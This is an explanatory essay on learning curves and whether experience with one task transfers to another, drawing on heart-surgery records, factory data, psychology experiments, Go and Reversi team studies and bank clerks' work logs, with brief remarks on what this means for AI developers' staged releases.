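# Does Experience with One Task Improve Performance on Another? Evidence from Surgery, Hospitals and Services, and What It Means for AI Developers

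## Learning curves and what counts as a related task

People and organizations usually get better at a task as they repeat it. A learning curve shows how the quality, speed or cost of their work changes with the number of times they have done the task. Economists and psychologists have drawn learning curves for shipyards, aircraft plants, pizza franchises and operating rooms. What happens when the task changes is less clear. The effect of experience with one task on performance of another is usually called transfer. It is called near transfer when the tasks are similar and far transfer when they are dissimilar.

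A heart surgeon in the late 1990s might have done several hundred bypass operations in the usual way. She opens the breastbone, a heart-lung machine takes over the circulation, the heart stops, and she sews a graft that carries blood around the blocked artery. Then a new version of the operation is introduced in which the heart keeps beating. Much of what she knows still applies because she still sews grafts, but she now works on a moving heart, without the machine or the specialist who runs it. Kc and Staats (2012), in *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, used the records of 71 surgeons in Massachusetts to study how much experience with the usual operation counts towards the new one.

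Researchers in this field call the beating-heart bypass the focal task and the surgeon's past beating-heart bypasses her focal experience. Her conventional heart operations are related experience, which means experience with tasks that are similar but not identical to the focal one. Years on the hospital's budget committee would be unrelated experience, because committee work has little or nothing in common with the bypass.

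Companies that build artificial intelligence, like surgeons, have reason to ask whether experience with one task improves performance on another. A chatbot answers a user's messages, mostly in text. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal, so it can delete a file as well as explain how to delete one. Some developers defend iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and learning from the use of each one, as a route to safety. That argument holds only if launching chatbots teaches a company something about launching agents, or about launching systems far more capable than today's. Nobody has data from hundreds of agent launches to fit a learning curve to, so the best-measured evidence on whether experience transfers between tasks comes from hospitals, factories and offices.

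### The shape of the curve

The classic form of the learning curve is a power law:

y = a × x^b

Here x counts repetitions, y is a measure where lower is better, such as minutes or errors, a is the value of y on the first attempt, and b is a negative number that sets how fast y falls. Each doubling of x multiplies y by 2^b, whether the doubling is from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000, so the improvement per doubling is 1 − 2^b. If b is −0.32, 2^b is about 0.8, and each doubling reduces y by about a fifth.

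The exponential form puts a floor under the cost:

y = m + (a − m) × e^(−r(x − 1))

The floor is m, and each repetition removes the same fraction of the remaining gap above it. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes the first time. The table shows how long it takes on later repetitions under a power curve, where the time falls by a fifth each time the number of repetitions doubles, and under an exponential curve with a floor of 40 minutes, where each repetition closes a tenth of the remaining gap.

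| Repetition | Power curve (minutes) | Exponential curve (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 94 |
| 4 | 64 | 84 |
| 8 | 51 | 69 |
| 16 | 41 | 52 |
| 32 | 33 | 42 |
| 64 | 26 | 40 |

Both curves have diminishing returns, but the veteran keeps improving for longer on the power curve. She still saves seven minutes between the 32nd and the 64th repetition, whereas on the exponential curve she has more or less finished learning by the 32nd.

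Early work favoured the power law. Evans, Brown and colleagues, in *Refining the Law of Practice*, attribute this to averaging. Individual learners follow exponential curves more closely, but quick learners level off early while slow ones keep improving, so the average of the two groups has a long tail that looks like a power law. They also dispute the assumption, shared by both formulas, that progress is fastest at the start and slows steadily. In a clear majority of the experimental tasks they analysed, a delayed exponential, which has a slow period before the main gains, fitted the data better. They measured response times, and it is unknown whether heart surgery follows the same pattern. If it does, someone who judged our surgeon on her first ten beating-heart operations could conclude too soon that her earlier experience had not helped.

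Real curves can also mislead because the work changes while people are learning it. Egelman, Epple and colleagues (2013), in *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment*, fitted power curves to ten years of weekly records from a factory that makes high-technology hardware components. Their curve rises because it measures output. Each 1% of additional cumulative production went with about 0.28% more weekly output from the same labour and product mix, or roughly 22% per doubling. In a simpler analysis, the gains seemed to taper off as experience grew, but the tapering disappeared once the researchers accounted for the special variants that customers ordered.

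### Adding a second kind of experience

To ask what related experience is worth, researchers give it a term of its own:

outcome = a + b1 × focal + b2 × related

Focal and related are now counts of past cases. The coefficient b1 is the change in the outcome associated with one more focal case, holding the number of related cases fixed, and b2 is the change associated with one more related case, holding the number of focal cases fixed. The ratio b2/b1 is the number of focal cases equivalent to one related case. A ratio of 1 means the two are interchangeable, and a ratio of 0.25 means four related cases are equivalent to one focal case.

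When the outcome is an event such as death, the left-hand side is usually the logarithm of its odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 4% risk of death means odds of 4 to 96, or about 0.042. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, and a value below 1 means the event is less likely in the first group. One more case multiplies the odds by e^b. For example, b1 = −0.004 and b2 = −0.001 are round numbers close to what Kc and Staats estimated. Both are negative, so the odds of death fall with each additional case.

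With those values, 100 beating-heart operations multiply the odds of death by e^(−0.4), which is 0.67. This lowers a patient's risk of death from 4% to about 2.7%. A surgeon with no beating-heart operations but 400 conventional ones gets the same 0.67, since 400 × 0.001 is also 0.4. An odds ratio of 0.67 cuts the risk by about a third only because death is rare in this example. The same ratio would lower a 50% chance to 40%, a fall of a fifth.

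The ratio b2/b1 is useful but easy to overinterpret. It is an association, and some surgeons may be busy because they were good to begin with. It is also unstable when b1 is close to zero, because a small error in b1 then changes the ratio a lot. Its meaning also depends on how the equation measures experience. If the equation uses the logarithm of each count, as a power curve does, b2/b1 compares a 1% increase in related experience with a 1% increase in focal experience. Comparing single cases requires multiplying the ratio by the number of focal cases divided by the number of related cases. For a surgeon with 50 focal and 500 related cases, a ratio of 0.25 on the logarithmic scale means that one more related case is worth a fortieth of one more focal case.

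The simple equation also cannot distinguish whether earlier experience gives a person a head start or makes them learn faster afterwards, because a single b2 combines both effects. Egelman and colleagues could partly separate early effects from later ones. In their power curve, a product's effective experience is its own past output plus γ times the past output of the factory's other products, so γ is an exchange rate like b2/b1. For transfer from older generations of the factory's main product to a newer one, they estimated γ at about 3 during the newer product's first year and about 0.5 thereafter. Both estimates are imprecise, since they could not rule out a value of 1 for the first or zero for the second, but the pattern looks like a head start.

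### Weak transfer, no transfer, harm, and time spent elsewhere

Weak positive transfer means b2/b1 is between 0 and 1, so the related work helps, but less than the focal task would have. No transfer means the ratio is 0. Negative transfer means the earlier experience makes a person or organization worse at the new task than they would have been without it, so b2 has the opposite sign to b1. Egelman and colleagues describe the typical mechanism, in which workers apply what they learned on one product to another where it doesn't fit.

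Opportunity cost is different from all of these, and people often mistake it for negative transfer. With the same coefficients as before, a surgeon who has done 100 beating-heart operations has an odds ratio of 0.67 relative to a complete novice. A second surgeon, who has done 50 beating-heart and 50 conventional operations, has an odds ratio of 0.78, and a third, who has done only 50 beating-heart operations, has 0.82. The conventional operations helped the second surgeon, but 50 more beating-heart operations would have helped more. Someone who compared only the first two surgeons might wrongly conclude that the conventional operations did damage. Comparing the second surgeon with the third shows whether related experience does harm, while comparing the second with the first helps in deciding how to divide a working week.

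Kc and Staats describe a less visible problem, which is that a surgeon working out the details of a related operation has less attention for reflecting on the focal one. The related work could then slow her learning on the focal task without teaching her any wrong habits, and this might well appear as harm in a statistical model.

The factory data show that these labels can be hard to apply in practice. Egelman and colleagues at first found strongly negative transfer from newer generations of the product back to older ones (γ = −2.7). They suspected that their model had the timing wrong. When they let forward transfer in a product's first year differ from later years, the backward estimate shrank to −1.9 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A manager had told them that the firm concentrated its process improvements on newer products, which would leave older products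 with little benefit but would not in itself make them worse.

A finding of "no transfer" needs the same suspicion. Egelman and colleagues found no significant transfer in either direction between the factory's main product and its other goods, but only one of the two estimates is much evidence that experience failed to carry over. The estimate from the main product to the others was −0.13 with a standard error of 0.30, which is precise enough to rule out full transfer. The estimate in the other direction was 0.59 with a standard error of 1.72, which is too imprecise to distinguish large benefits from no effect or serious harm.

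### What makes two tasks related

Researchers must first decide which tasks are related, and they have done so in quite different ways. Kc and Staats grouped tasks by organ, so they counted every other heart operation as related, even valve repairs with no bypass. Boh, Slaughter and Espinosa (2007), in *Learning from experience in software development*, grouped tasks by the software system a developer at a telecommunications firm was working on. Schilling, Vidal and colleagues (2003), in *Learning by Doing Something Else*, grouped them by the game people played. Egelman and colleagues treated products with the same shape and use as one line and put fourteen other kinds of goods in a separate group, although everything the factory made relied on the same scientific principles.

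So a positive result for "related" surgery and a null result for "other" hardware need not conflict. A valve repair may be closer to a bypass than one electronic component is to another nine times its size, but there is no common scale for comparing them. Researchers also choose how broadly to define the focal task. Kc and Staats count bypasses of one artery and of four as focal experience, treating them as sub-tasks, or versions of one task that differ in detail. A researcher who defined the focal task more narrowly would count some of those cases as related experience, and b2/b1 would probably change even though the surgeons' knowledge had not.

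The claim that experience carries over between related tasks is circular if researchers call tasks related because experience carries over between them. They need to measure similarity before looking at performance, perhaps by the steps that the tasks share. Egelman and colleagues had engineers list 77 process steps across the generations of the main product and estimate how much machinery and staff the generations had in common. In the surgical case, both operations involve sewing the graft, but only conventional surgery uses the heart-lung machine. Even there, Kc and Staats leave open whether the useful part of conventional surgery lies in the steps that the two operations share or in the others.

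### Who does the learning

A surgeon's performance depends partly on her own skill and judgement, partly on nurses who know what she will ask for next, and partly on the hospital's equipment and routines. Even within one workplace, how much experience transfers between tasks can therefore depend on whether we study the individual, the team or the organization. Boh and colleagues found that specialized experience mattered most for software developers working individually, while experience with related systems mattered relatively more for teams.

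An organization can also retain knowledge that none of its current staff had to learn. Engineers at the hardware factory used what they learned from early product generations to redesign the testing equipment, so new operators benefit from those lessons without having to learn them. This may be one reason Egelman and colleagues found no sign that the plant's knowledge faded over time.

AI adds another learner, the model itself. The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, and it learns when the developer's training process adjusts them. Answering questions, even a million of them, does not by itself change the numbers. A model can use what a user told it earlier in a conversation, or notes that the surrounding software has stored, but its numbers stay the same until the developer trains it again, perhaps on records of those same conversations. The developer's staff may have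 learned a good deal in the meantime from watching people use and misuse the product. The number of repetitions also depends on which learner is meant, since a company may have made a dozen launches while its models' training has covered an enormous number of conversations.

The surgeon's question, whether experience with one task improves performance on another, is therefore two questions for AI developers. The first is whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation still refuses them when it works as an agent. The second is whether staff who have handled several chatbot launches will handle an agent launch any better as a result. A yes to one is weak evidence for a yes to the other, since a model could apply its training perfectly as an agent even if the company gave it access to the wrong server.

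## Laboratory experiments on transfer and interference

In a laboratory, psychologists can randomly assign people to different training, whereas hospitals don't randomly choose which surgeons will do conventional bypasses before they try beating-heart ones. The psychologists train one group on a task, give another group different training or none, and test both on a new task. If assignment is random and the groups are large enough, a difference on the new task very probably comes from the training.

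### Shared elements

Around 1900, many teachers believed that practice strengthened general faculties such as attention and memory, so that a pupil who worked hard at Latin would reason better about everything else. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this belief in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. In one experiment, people practised marking every word containing both an e and an s on a printed page. The two psychologists tested them before and after this practice on marking other kinds of words and letters.

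In another experiment, six people estimated the areas of various shapes. They then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, learning the true area after each guess, and retook the original test. All but one of the people compared improved more on shapes that resembled the practice rectangles than on other shapes. Some people made no progress on the test shapes, even though they had become much better at estimating the rectangles.

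Skill could be even narrower. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres but 3.1 for areas of 42. With ten guesses at each size, a single jump could be luck, but Thorndike and Woodworth checked six series of guesses and found too many jumps in four of them to be explained by chance.

They concluded that practice carries over from one task to another only where the two share elements. An element can be a mental habit as well as a movement or a fact. The one exception to the pattern was a person who had noticed their own tendency to guess too low and had learned to correct for it, a habit that works for triangles as well as rectangles.

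The experiment was small and had no untrained comparison group. The missing group matters less than it might seem, because people tend to do better the second time they take a test even without training, which would have made transfer look larger than it was. The bigger problem is that the theory is circular unless researchers list the shared elements beforehand, as the engineers at the hardware factory did.

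Thorndike and Woodworth also pointed out that they had measured how well people did on a test, not how fast they could improve. No one tested whether work on one task speeds up learning on another until about a century later, with teams playing board games.

### When the old response is wrong

Earlier experience can also make performance worse, which shared elements alone can't explain. In *The Similarity Paradox in Human Learning*, Charles Osgood (1949) explained this harm by distinguishing the similarity of the situations from the similarity of the responses they call for. When situations are similar, earlier experience helps if the right response stays the same and hurts if it changes.

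Suppose a nurse has learned that when an amber light flashes on an infusion pump, she should press the left-hand button. The ward then buys a new pump. What Osgood's account implies depends on the design of the pump:

| On the new pump | Situation | Right response | Expected effect of the old habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly paler amber light, left-hand button | Similar | Same | Helps |
| The same amber light, right-hand button | Same | Different | Harms |
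| A buzzer, and a dial to turn | Different | Different | Little either way |

The pump that feels most familiar may therefore be the most dangerous, because a nurse who used the old pump has to overcome a left-hand habit that a nurse who had never seen it would not have.

Osgood drew largely on experiments in which people memorized pairs of words and then had to give a new partner for each old cue. Each cue has one right answer, so changing the answers changes the whole task. Real jobs usually change less than that. A driver who moves to a country where people drive on the other side of the road must unlearn some habits, but she still knows how to brake, steer and judge distances. *Transfer Learning in Humans*, an online review of this literature, uses driving as its example of negative transfer. It reports that such cases seem fairly uncommon, but raises the possibility that they may be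 more common than they appear.

Cooper and Kagel (2004) found a clear case of interference in signalling games, where one player knows something the other does not and has to consider what each move will reveal. Partway through, they changed the payoffs so that a different way of playing became the stable outcome. People playing alone then played less strategically than newcomers to the game, which is negative transfer in the strict sense. Teams of two played more strategically than newcomers, perhaps because a partner could question why they were still playing the old way. This difference is another reason to be careful about applying results from individuals to teams or companies.

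Abraham Luchins (1942), in *Mechanization in Problem Solving*, showed that a few practice problems can form a habit that interferes with solving later ones. He asked people to measure out an amount of water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 quarts, they could get 100 quarts by filling the biggest jar, pouring off 21, and then pouring off 3 twice. After several problems that this method solved, he gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 quarts and asked for 20. The long method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. About four in five of the practised people kept using the long method on problems like this one, while hardly anyone without the practice used it.

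Those people lost only a few seconds of pouring, but practice did more harm on the next problem. The jars held 28, 76 and 3, and the target was 25. The long method gives 42, while the solution is 28 − 3. Well over half of the practised people failed to solve it, compared with roughly one in twenty of the unpractised. Luchins had some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers before they went on, which helped some but by no means all of them.

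The habit in Luchins's experiment formed after only a few puzzles, so interference can affect novices as well as veterans. Veterans do not necessarily suffer more from it. They may have stronger habits, but they have probably also met more cases where those habits fail.

A switching cost is a different and usually much briefer kind of interference. In *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell (1995) showed people a letter and a digit together. Every two turns, people switched between saying whether the digit was odd or even and saying whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant. They were slower and made more mistakes on the first turn after each switch, even though they knew it was coming. More time to prepare reduced the switching cost but did not eliminate it. These people already knew both tasks well, and the delay lasted a fraction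 of a second. Such delays can add up for a clerk who changes tasks many times a day, as researchers have measured at a bank, but they are weak evidence of whether knowing one task makes a person worse at another.

### Knowing the answer and not using it

Experience can also fail to help because people do not notice that it applies. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used an old puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour. A strong ray will destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue it passes through, and a weak ray will harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about one person in ten finds this solution without help.

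Gick and Holyoak first had people read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads are mined to explode under a large force, so he divides his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. In one experiment, 92% of the people who got a hint that an earlier story might help solved the tumour problem, compared with 20% of those who got no hint. Nearly everyone could use the story, but without a hint most people didn't think of it, even though they had read it only minutes before.

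In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), the same two researchers gave people two stories with the same solution and asked how the stories were alike. These readers solved the tumour problem without a hint more often than people who had read only one story. Those who clearly described the shared principle did best. Comparing the stories seems to have helped them separate the principle from details such as the soldiers and the roads. This is the best laboratory evidence that varied experience teaches something repetition does not.

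In *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci (2002) argued that psychologists had disagreed about far transfer for a hundred years partly because they meant different things by "far". Two tasks can differ in subject, in physical setting, in how much time passes between them, in purpose, in whether people work alone or together, and in whether the work is written, spoken or done by hand. Gick and Holyoak's tumour and fortress problems, for example, differ in subject, but participants read both on paper, in the same room, within an hour. Transfer also depends on whether people are supposed to carry over a fixed procedure or a general principle, and on whether anyone prompts them to use it. Barnett and Ceci found some evidence of far transfer, but few experiments in which the tasks were far apart in several of these ways at once. Their review therefore gives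 little support to a general claim that far transfer does or does not happen.

Long courses have done better than short drills. In the largest trial in *Transfer Learning in Humans*, by Herrnstein and colleagues (1986), 895 Venezuelan pupils took either a decision-making course, four days a week for a year, or another course. The decision-making group scored higher by 0.35 and 0.43 standard deviations on two tests of general ability and by 0.11 on a third. A lead of 0.43 would move an average pupil to about the 67th percentile, and a lead of 0.11 to about the 54th. It is unclear what the other pupils were taught, so it is hard to know how much of the lead came from learning decision-making.

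The results for memory drills, video games, chess and music lessons are more discouraging. Sala, Aksayli, Tatlidil and colleagues (2019) pooled earlier meta-analyses of such programmes in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*. People improved at tasks similar to those they had practised. The gain on distant tasks was about zero once the researchers compared trainees with people who had done some other activity instead and adjusted for unpublished failures. Shared elements can explain both results. A year of lessons on how to weigh evidence probably includes some of what a reasoning test requires, whereas a memory drill may include little that is useful elsewhere.

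### Go, Reversi and cribbage

The experiments described so far test how earlier experience affects a later task. Managers more often have to decide whether people should do one kind of work all week or several, and Schilling and colleagues designed their experiment around that choice. All their teams played Go, a board game in which players place black and white stones on a grid and try to surround territory. Some teams played only Go, some alternated it with Reversi, a related game that also involves black and white pieces and capturing territory, and some alternated it with cribbage, an unrelated card game. The researchers measured every team's performance at Go.

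*Learning to Be Strategic*, by Vidal and Schilling, describes the routine in detail for ten teams that played only Go. The researchers recruited people with flyers that offered $100 for "basic problem-solving tasks" and did not mention games. They turned away anyone who had played Go before, and hid that question among others about newspapers, tennis and golf so that nobody could guess its purpose. Each team of three played together against a computer for five hours a day on two consecutive days, completing 142 games on average. The players took the games seriously, and monitors saw them argue heatedly over moves and cheer high scores.

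To compare learning rates, the researchers fitted a power curve to the scores, where x is the number of games a team had played and b is the team's learning rate. Here b is positive because scores rise. Go scores fluctuate, particularly when a team tries something new, so the researchers averaged them over each hour and related the average to the number of games the team had completed by the end of the previous hour. They also controlled for the number of games the team played during the hour, since some teams rushed and others debated every move. Among the Go-only teams, Vidal and Schilling estimated b at 0.167, which means that scores rose by about 12% each time the number of games doubled.

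Schilling and colleagues estimated a separate learning rate, b, for each of their three conditions. Teams that alternated Go with Reversi learned Go significantly faster than teams that played only Go or alternated it with cribbage. The learning rates of the Go-only and cribbage teams did not differ significantly.

The researchers think that playing two similar games helps players grasp principles that apply to both, either through a sudden insight or without their being aware of it. People who read two stories in Gick and Holyoak's experiments seem to have done something similar. The cribbage teams' results rule out the possibility that a change of game helped only by keeping people fresh, because cribbage should then have helped as well.

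These results do not rule out the explanation Thorndike and Woodworth would have given, that Reversi may simply share some elements with Go, such as thinking several moves ahead on a grid. Playing Reversi would then be partly practice for Go, and players could improve without grasping any principle. If people improve by comparing the tasks, a manager should have them switch back and forth and talk about what the tasks have in common. If the improvement comes from shared elements, the order hardly matters. An experiment could test which explanation is right by having some teams play all their Reversi first and others alternate between the two games, with the same number of games in each case.

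A third possibility is that the Reversi teams experimented more. *Learn More & Faster By Doing Something Else (That's Similar)* (Christian, 2004) quotes a remark from the paper that teams with more variable scores did slightly better overall, which the researchers had not predicted. Trying odd strategies would make scores vary, and alternating between games might encourage teams to try them. Research on software training fits this loosely. According to *Transfer Learning in Humans*, a 2008 meta-analysis by Keith and Frese found that people who were encouraged to make mistakes during training did better afterwards than people taught to avoid them. The difference was 0.8 standard deviations when they had to adapt what they had learned to a new problem. It appeared only where learners could tell clearly that they had made a mistake.

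### How far to trust the result

Christian also complained that the study "reeks of college student participants", but its main weakness is probably that it compared only one related game with one unrelated game. Cribbage differs from Go in many ways besides being unrelated to it, such as using cards and involving a good deal of luck, so the experiment shows only that Reversi helped with Go more than cribbage did. Testing the effect of relatedness in general would require repeating the experiment with a range of games, ideally after independent judges had rated how similar they were.

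The number of teams matters more than the number of hours. Vidal and Schilling's ten teams produced 100 hourly averages, but ten averages from one team carry much less information than ten from different teams, because a talented team will tend to do well every hour. With so few teams in a condition, a couple of talented ones could change the estimated slope. For the same reason, the lack of a significant difference between the Go-only and cribbage teams is weak evidence that they learned equally fast.

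A steeper curve is also not the same as a better team. Vidal and Schilling found that teams which had studied the instruction sheets more closely started well ahead and then improved more slowly. On their estimates the head start would have run out after about 94 games. Anyone who looked only at the slopes would conclude that reading the instructions was a mistake, when the studious teams scored higher on average over the two days. (The teams decided for themselves how much to read and reported it afterwards, so even in a laboratory this particular comparison does not establish a cause.)

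Playing a second game also takes time away from the first. Suppose two teams start at the same level and each plays 142 games. One plays only Go, with Vidal and Schilling's learning rate, b, of 0.167, and multiplies its score by about 2.3. The other gives half its games to Reversi and so plays 71 games of Go. If x counts only games of Go, as it does in their analysis, the second team needs a b of about 0.194, roughly a sixth higher, to reach the same Go score. Related variety can therefore speed up learning per game and still leave a team with a lower Go score at the end of the second day, though that team would also have learned to play Reversi.

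The closest follow-up, *Varied Experience, Team Familiarity, and Learning* (Staats, Gino and Pisano, 2009), leaves these doubts unresolved. It used the same two games with 72 students in 24 teams, who played for eight hours over two days. Every team alternated between blocks of four games of Go and four of Reversi, because learners who switch tasks too quickly get confused and carry little over. After two hours, the researchers reshuffled half of the teams. The teams that stayed together then learned Go significantly faster than the reshuffled ones. Their members also felt safer taking risks in front of one another, scoring 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 in the reshuffled teams.

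Staats and colleagues suggest that this could explain why an earlier study of pizza shops, where staff turnover was about 300% a year, found no benefit from varied work. Perhaps people need to know their colleagues before they can use what they learn from varied work. That's a reasonable guess, but no team in their experiment played only Go, so the results can't rule out that familiar teams learn everything faster. Researchers have since disputed the data in several of Gino's other papers, and she denies wrongdoing. An independent repeat of the original three-way comparison would be more useful than another variation on it.

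### Varied practice outside board games

Experiments on movement and memory give the Go result some indirect support. The neatest is Kerr and Booth's 1978 bean-bag experiment, which *The Role of Variability in Learning Generalization* singles out because it avoids a common flaw. People who practise on varied material may do well on a new test item simply because it is more likely to resemble something they have already done. Kerr and Booth had one group throw from a single position and another from different positions, then tested both from the first group's practice position. The group with varied practice still threw more accurately.

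This result is hard to explain with a simple version of the shared-elements theory, which implies that practicing the task itself should help most because it shares every element. The varied group may have learned how force relates to distance, which applies to any throw. But that relation is smooth, and it isn't obvious that running a hospital ward or playing Go involves anything like it.

The change must also be fairly small, at least for physical skills. Celnik's team found that people learned a movement better when one practice session differed slightly from the others. In PsyPost's *Want to learn a new skill faster?*, he compares the useful change to slightly adjusting a tennis racket's weight. He adds that playing badminton between tennis sessions seems to bring no significant benefit, though he was drawing on his team's then-unpublished work. Yet badminton looks much more similar to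 tennis than Reversi does to Go.

Matthias Brunmair and Tobias Richter (2019), in *Similarity Matters*, pooled 59 studies that compared mixed practice with practice on one kind of material at a time. Mixed practice improved learning by about 0.4 standard deviations on average. It helped most for learning to recognize painters by their style, helped less in mathematics, and hurt word learning. The benefit was larger when the categories were easy to confuse, probably because seeing similar painters' work side by side draws attention to the differences. This explanation is nearly the opposite of the one for the Go result, that players notice what two tasks have in common. Both could be true, but the average from these studies is not a replication of Schilling and colleagues' result.

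### Ten hours and ten years

Random assignment matters because correlations between varied experience and success are easy to misread. In a 2024 article from the University of Illinois College of Education, the psychologist Stine-Morrow notes that world-class athletes are more likely than national-class ones to have played several sports when they were young, and that Nobel laureates more often studied or worked outside their own discipline. Variety may have made them better. It is equally plausible that gifted children get invited onto more teams, or that people with unusual ability are freer to explore other fields. Their careers alone can't show which explanation is right. The Go experiment avoids this problem because the teams did not choose their second game.

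The Go teams were beginners who played for ten hours at most, so they were still on the steep part of the learning curve, where almost any useful idea produces a visible gain. A surgeon who has done 500 operations may already have learned everything she could from a related operation, or she may have reached the point where she learns nothing from more of the same and only something different will help. Both are plausible, and an experiment that ends on the second afternoon is too short to show which is true.

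The teams also received unusually good feedback. A game of Go takes about ten minutes and ends with a score, so a team that borrows a bad idea from Reversi finds out before the next game. A surgeon may wait months for a complication to appear, and even then may not know whether a borrowed idea or the patient's arteries caused it. Surgeons are also less free to experiment, because a bad result can harm a patient. And three people around a computer have no purchasing department, inherited procedures or staff turnover, so studying them reveals very little about how an organization carries experience from one kind of work to another.

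## Work logs from a bank and software services

In *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks*, Staats and Gino (2012) studied whether variety still helps people who have done a job thousands of times. They used computer records of how long clerks at Shinsei Bank, a mid-sized Japanese bank, took to complete each task in processing home loans. The clerks repeated short tasks more than a hundred times a day, and the records cover two and a half years, compared with the ten hours that the Go teams played.

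### A production line for mortgages

Staats and Gino studied 17 stages of the line. At one stage, a clerk checked that a scanned image matched the paper document. At others, clerks read the image on one screen and typed its contents into a form on a second screen, requested a credit report, or entered a property valuation. At the final stage, a clerk with no special training in credit approved or rejected the loan against preset standards. The average task took 2.74 minutes. Staats and Gino analysed 598,393 tasks done by 111 people. They excluded another 29 people who had done fewer than 200 tasks each, most of whom had left within days.

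In most offices a manager decides who gets varied work, and she may well give it to her best people, who would be fast for reasons other than variety. At Shinsei, software made the assignments. It placed each clerk at a stage in the morning, usually the one where she had last worked, and if forms piled up at another stage, it sent the next available clerk there. Clerks did not ask for variety, and managers said they didn't use it as a reward. Within a stage, the software handed out loans without regard to the borrower or the amount. Whether a clerk had a varied day therefore depended mostly on who was absent and where the backlog was.

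Staats and Gino tested whether work was assigned to clerks in a way that was close to random. They gave each clerk's day a variety score, which is 0 for a day spent at one stage and 0.75 for a day split evenly between four. If managers had been steering varied work towards certain people, those people would have had consistently higher or lower scores. Only seven of 110 clerks had scores that stood out in this way, and about six would be expected by chance.

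This test reduces the concern about which clerks got varied days, but it doesn't address which clerks stayed in the job. Clerks who stayed for 10,000 tasks may have differed from those who left after 1,000. The analysis compares each clerk with herself at other times, which removes lasting differences in ability but not every difference in how quickly clerks tire of typing.

### Within a day

Slightly simplified, the model is:

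log(time) = b1 × same stage today + b2 × other stages today + b3 × same stage on earlier days + b4 × other stages on earlier days + controls

Focal experience counts the tasks the clerk has already done at the same stage, and related experience counts those done at the other 16 stages. The controls include the stage, the clerk, the workload, the day of the week and the year. Because the outcome is the logarithm of time spent on the task, a coefficient of −0.0003 means that each additional earlier task is associated with about 0.03% less time on the current one.

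Each task a clerk had already done at the same stage that day cut her time on the next task by about 0.034%, and each task at another stage cut it by about 0.012%. On a task of average length, 0.034% is only a twentieth of a second, but a clerk does many tasks. The ratio of the second effect to the first (b2/b1) is 0.36, so she needed almost three tasks at other stages to get the benefit of one at the same stage.

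Even that may overstate how much carried over. A clerk who has been typing for two hours has warmed up, whatever she has been typing, and this would appear in the model as a benefit of related experience.

When Staats and Gino let the two kinds of experience interact in their model, they also found that 100 tasks at other stages reduced the value of each same-stage task that day by about a quarter. In their example, a clerk who spends the whole day at one stage does her 100th task 3.7% faster than average, while a clerk who divides the day equally between four stages does hers 2.3% faster. Both clerks improve, so dividing the day has an opportunity cost but doesn't cause negative transfer.

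The result appears to conflict with the Go experiment, in which the teams that alternated between two related games learned faster. Staats and Gino point out that the Go players were beginners who worked in teams, enjoyed the task and could stop to think. A clerk with a queue of forms has little time to think about what the forms have in common.

### Over many days

The ratio was much the same at first for experience from earlier days, with a new clerk gaining about a third as much from a task at another stage as from one at the same stage. The gains then shrank, and eventually more experience of either kind was associated with slower work, so completion time followed a U-shaped curve. In the model without combined effects, the turning point came after about 6,300 tasks at the same stage or about 8,900 at other stages.

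Returns to focal work fall faster than returns to work elsewhere, so as a clerk gains focal experience, a task elsewhere becomes more valuable relative to a focal one. On the published coefficients, a clerk who has done 3,000 tasks elsewhere and about 4,900 at her usual stage would gain as much from one more task elsewhere as from one more at her usual stage. Beyond about 4,900 usual-stage tasks, she would gain more from the task elsewhere. A single value of b2/b1 would hide this change, which suggests that the value of related experience depends on how much focal experience a person already has.

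Over the longer period, the two kinds of experience also reinforced each other. A clerk who had worked at only one stage was fastest after about 4,300 tasks there. A clerk who had also done 3,000 tasks at other stages kept improving until about 5,400 tasks at her own stage, and one who had done 6,000 elsewhere kept improving until about 6,400.

Staats and Gino illustrate the long-run difference with two hypothetical clerks who each do 100 tasks a day until they reach 10,000. One always works at the same stage, and the other splits each day among four stages. Staats and Gino calculate that the clerk with varied work would end up 23% faster.

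The paper's coefficients also show how the two clerks get there. The table compares their task times with those of a clerk with no experience from earlier days. It uses the version of the model with a single combined effect, and leaves out same-day experience and the time lost when switching tasks.

| Tasks completed | All at one stage | Split evenly over four stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7% less time | 4% less time |
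| 5,000 | 8% less time | 8% less time |
| 7,500 | 4% less time | 11% less time |
| 10,000 | 7% more time | 14% less time |

The specialist is faster for about the first 50 working days. The clerk who does varied tasks then overtakes her, largely because the specialist slows down. By her 10,000th task, the specialist is slower than a newcomer. If she had stayed at her best level, the other clerk's lead would be about 6% instead of 23%.

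The records contain little evidence about such a specialist. Staats and Gino describe 10,000 tasks as about one standard deviation above the mean, which is true of a clerk's total. For tasks at a single stage, the mean is 2,326, and 10,000 is more than three standard deviations above it. The model also uses a squared term, so its curve has to turn somewhere. Even if clerks' times levelled off and stayed there, as they would on the exponential learning curve, the fitted curve might turn upwards at the far end. A more flexible version of the model, also reported in the paper, implies that the 10,000-task specialist would take more than twice as long as a beginner, which is hard to believe of someone copying data from a form.

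The 23% is therefore much less certain than the direction of the result. The evidence that variety becomes more useful with experience is reasonably good, since the result held under several other ways of fitting the model and without the data from 2009, when the financial crisis was under way and everyone worked more slowly. "Long-run" here means about five months of work, or 10,000 tasks at 100 a day.

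Staats and Gino recommend keeping people at one stage during a day and moving them between days. This follows sensibly from the two sets of results, but the study did not test the combined schedule directly. They suggest a field experiment, in which a bank could randomly assign some clerks to that schedule and others to a fixed stage.

### Boredom, or something learned?

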